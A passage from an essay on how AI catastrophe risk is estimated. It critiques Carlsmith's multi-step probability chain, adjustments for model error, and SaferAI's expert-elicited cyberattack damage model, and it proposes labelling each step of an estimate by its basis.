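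It is doubtful that such a model is testable, because people can discover that a chain is inconsistent, incomplete or badly worded without learning whether 40% is the right value for disempowerment. Beard and colleagues warn that "clarity does not imply objectivity". One of their examples is the pair of estimates of the risk from enhanced influenza, which used the same toy model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. In the online discussion of the Analytica version, one person defended it as a mathematical model, but he meant mainly the early, technical steps. For the later ones he would consult experts, as he would about the chance of a war over Taiwan.

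Some models can be tested. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, its makers can see that it needs a review. Carlsmith's chain makes no prediction that anyone could check so soon, since the first harm it mentions is a trillion dollars of damage.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Suppose a forecaster accepts all six of Carlsmith's values but suspects that the chain is wrong in some other way, perhaps because it leaves out a route to disaster. Her final probability should then be

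P = (1 − e) × m + e × r,

where m is the model's answer, e is the chance that the model is wrong, and r is the risk if it is.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this step makes any final figure a guess. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says forecasters must account for how error-prone their own assessments are, and that this often matters more than anything else for improbable disasters. But no model can supply e or r, because both concern what happens when the model fails. A forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice has to guess them, even if her model is good.

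The guess for r can easily affect the final figure more than the data does. If m is Carlsmith's 5.1% and e is 20%, the final figure is 4.3% when r is 1% and 14.1% when r is 50%. Raising the timelines step from 65% to 80% would add only about one percentage point to either figure.

The Analytica version includes the general considerations partly to make up for unknown errors in detailed models. By default, it gives the chain more weight than those considerations, but the workshop participants preferred equal weights. If the general considerations pointed to a risk of 1%, a simple average weighted three to one in favour of the chain would lower Carlsmith's 5.1% to 4.1%. Equal weights would lower it to about 3%, and a user has no measurement to help her choose between the two weightings.

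The argument also seems to apply to asteroids, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception. Suppose the ceiling on the risk is 1 in 10,000, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance (e) that the astronomers' model is wrong, and the risk in that case (r) could be anything. The ceiling rises to 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it is a guess. Astronomers can answer this, because evidence from outside the model limits how wrong it can be. If large impacts were far more common than they think, the Earth and the Moon would have more craters. So allowing for model error turns a forecast into a guess only when nothing outside the model limits e and r, and for AI catastrophe very little does.

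A critic can at least check whether guesses are consistent with each other. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. She also says that she would raise this to 1 in 1,000 if AI-run hackers ever shut down a national power grid, and that there is a 5% chance of that happening. Multiplying the last two figures gives 1 in 20,000, five times her total, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. This check is useful, but it wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor. They want reasons that a sceptic has to accept, and two people can each be consistent and still disagree by a factor of 1,000.

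A better reply is that a forecaster can publish more than P. If she reports m, e and r separately, other people can check how she calculated m and put in their own values for the rest. The final figure is still a guess, but it is kept separate from the parts that aren't.

### Two tests

One can test an estimate at each of Sawyer's two stages instead of arguing over what to call it. To test the inputs, one holds the data fixed, has informed people supply their own opinions for the other steps, and measures how much the total changes. To test the combination, one checks whether the people who made the estimate accept the product or replace it with another number.

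The test of inputs is easy to run on the values from Carlsmith and his reviewers. The table uses the nine complete sets of values that remain after excluding Thorstad's, and its products are calculated from them.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Range of the product | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five later steps | Timelines, at 65% | 0.9% to 37% | 42 |
| Timelines, from 25% to 90% | The later steps, at Carlsmith's values | 2.0% to 7.1% | 3.6 |

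Changing the opinion-based steps moves the total far more than changing the step with the best data, even when that step varies as widely as people's estimates of it did before most of the data existed. By this test, the 5.1% estimate is mainly a judgement.

How much movement is acceptable depends on what the number is for. Rowe and Beard distinguish between predicting a catastrophe, ranking several risks, and helping different groups to coordinate. An insurer needs a fairly exact probability, but groups that want to work together may only need a limit they can all accept, even an extreme one. Suppose the question is whether the risk exceeds 0.5%. All nine products are above that when timelines is held at 65%, but Ben Garfinkel's is 0.4% with his own 30% for timelines. Thorstad's product and the product of the superforecasters' medians are below 0.5% either way.

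Several chain estimates do badly on the test of combination. Carlsmith later raised his total without giving new values for the steps, some of his reviewers stated totals that differed from their products, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cuts its product by more than half. These adjustments may well have been right, since a chain can leave out routes or overlook other evidence. But the number each person believes then comes from informal judgement, and the chain is only one of the things they considered.

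A forecaster can also pass this test by cheating, perhaps unintentionally, if she adjusts the values until their product looks right. Garfinkel was surprised by how low a risk his values implied. If he had raised a few of them, he would not have needed to override the product, and nobody could have told. The combination is mechanical only if the forecaster settles the values before seeing their product.

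### SaferAI's estimates of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their basic calculation multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack.

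They first use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system with a certain score on Cybench or BountyBench, two benchmarks of cybersecurity skill. SaferAI had already tried this idea with Cybench in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The benchmark scores are measurements, but nobody has measured how many more criminals will launch attacks once an AI system can solve a given task, so that link is a bridging judgement.

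For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts supplied these judgements, discussed their differences and then answered again. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues also had language models answer as if they were experts. The humans and the language models worked from the same benchmark scores, so their answers can be compared to test the inputs.

The language models and the human experts gave similar probabilities. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the language models often expected a much smaller increase. The language models therefore arrived at a lower total risk, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about more capable AI. The human experts also differed from each other much more on quantities than on probabilities, and more on harder tasks.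 The language models may be poor at this kind of estimate, but that can't explain the pattern of disagreement among the humans.

To see why the quantities cause so much trouble, suppose two experts look at the same benchmark score and agree exactly on what it means for an attacker's chance of success.

| Factor | Without AI | Cautious expert | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 200 |
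| Attacks per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $158 million | $960 million |

Their totals differ by a factor of six. In a chain of probabilities, an opinion can't raise the total above the product of the measured steps. Here the measured part sets no upper limit, because an expert can always imagine more attackers or costlier attacks.

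Estimates based on the same score also differ most for hard benchmark tasks. These tasks represent the more capable systems that attackers may have in a few years, which forecasters most need to assess.

The model does better on the test of combination, because Murray and colleagues run the estimates through a Monte Carlo simulation and report the results. One expert checked the language models' values for implausible ones, but those values were inputs to the simulation. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they don't replace the totals with other figures.

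"Hybrid" describes this estimate more fairly than it describes Carlsmith's chain. Attack records support the starting values, and cybercrime causes damage every year, so there is some chance of discovering that an estimate is badly wrong. But the most important part, how much AI adds to the damage, is still largely judgement.

### Labelling the steps

Murray and colleagues hope that publishing detailed numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree. In their own results, they trace much of the gap between humans and language models to the quantities. A single label on the total would have hidden this source of disagreement. Baum likewise observes that decision-makers are often less interested in the number than in the analysis behind it.

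A forecaster can label each part of the estimate instead. For Carlsmith's chain, the labels might look like this.

| Part of the estimate | Basis | What a reader has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines, 65% | Measured trends and a bridging judgement | Progress on software tasks is a fair guide to the abilities that bring power |
| Incentives, 80% | Opinion, informed by what companies build and sell | Demand for today's agents will extend to systems with broad strategic awareness |
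| Alignment difficulty, 40% | Opinion, with some related experiments | Results from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones |
| High-impact failures, 65% | Opinion, with a record of small failures | Small failures say something about trillion-dollar ones |
| Disempowerment, 40% | Opinion | The forecaster's picture of how people would respond |
| Catastrophe, 95% | Largely moral opinion | A permanent loss of human control would nearly always be a disaster |
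| Other routes, one or two percentage points | Opinion | The chain covers most of the risk |

When METR publishes a new time horizon, the forecaster can update the timelines row, and readers can see which rows she didn't change. If she changes another row at the same time, she has to say why. Readers who reject the estimate can name the row they object to, which is more useful than arguing about whether the total counts as data.

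But most people will never see the table. Rowe and Beard complain that policymakers and journalists tend to turn even a range into a single figure, by taking the middle or one of the ends, so the table's labels are unlikely to be passed on. A forecaster who wants the basis of an estimate to be passed on can state it in the same sentence as the number, as in "about 5%, from multiplying six judgements, one of them informed by measured trends". For the asteroid example, the sentence would be "at most 1 in 10,000, from the observed rate of impacts".
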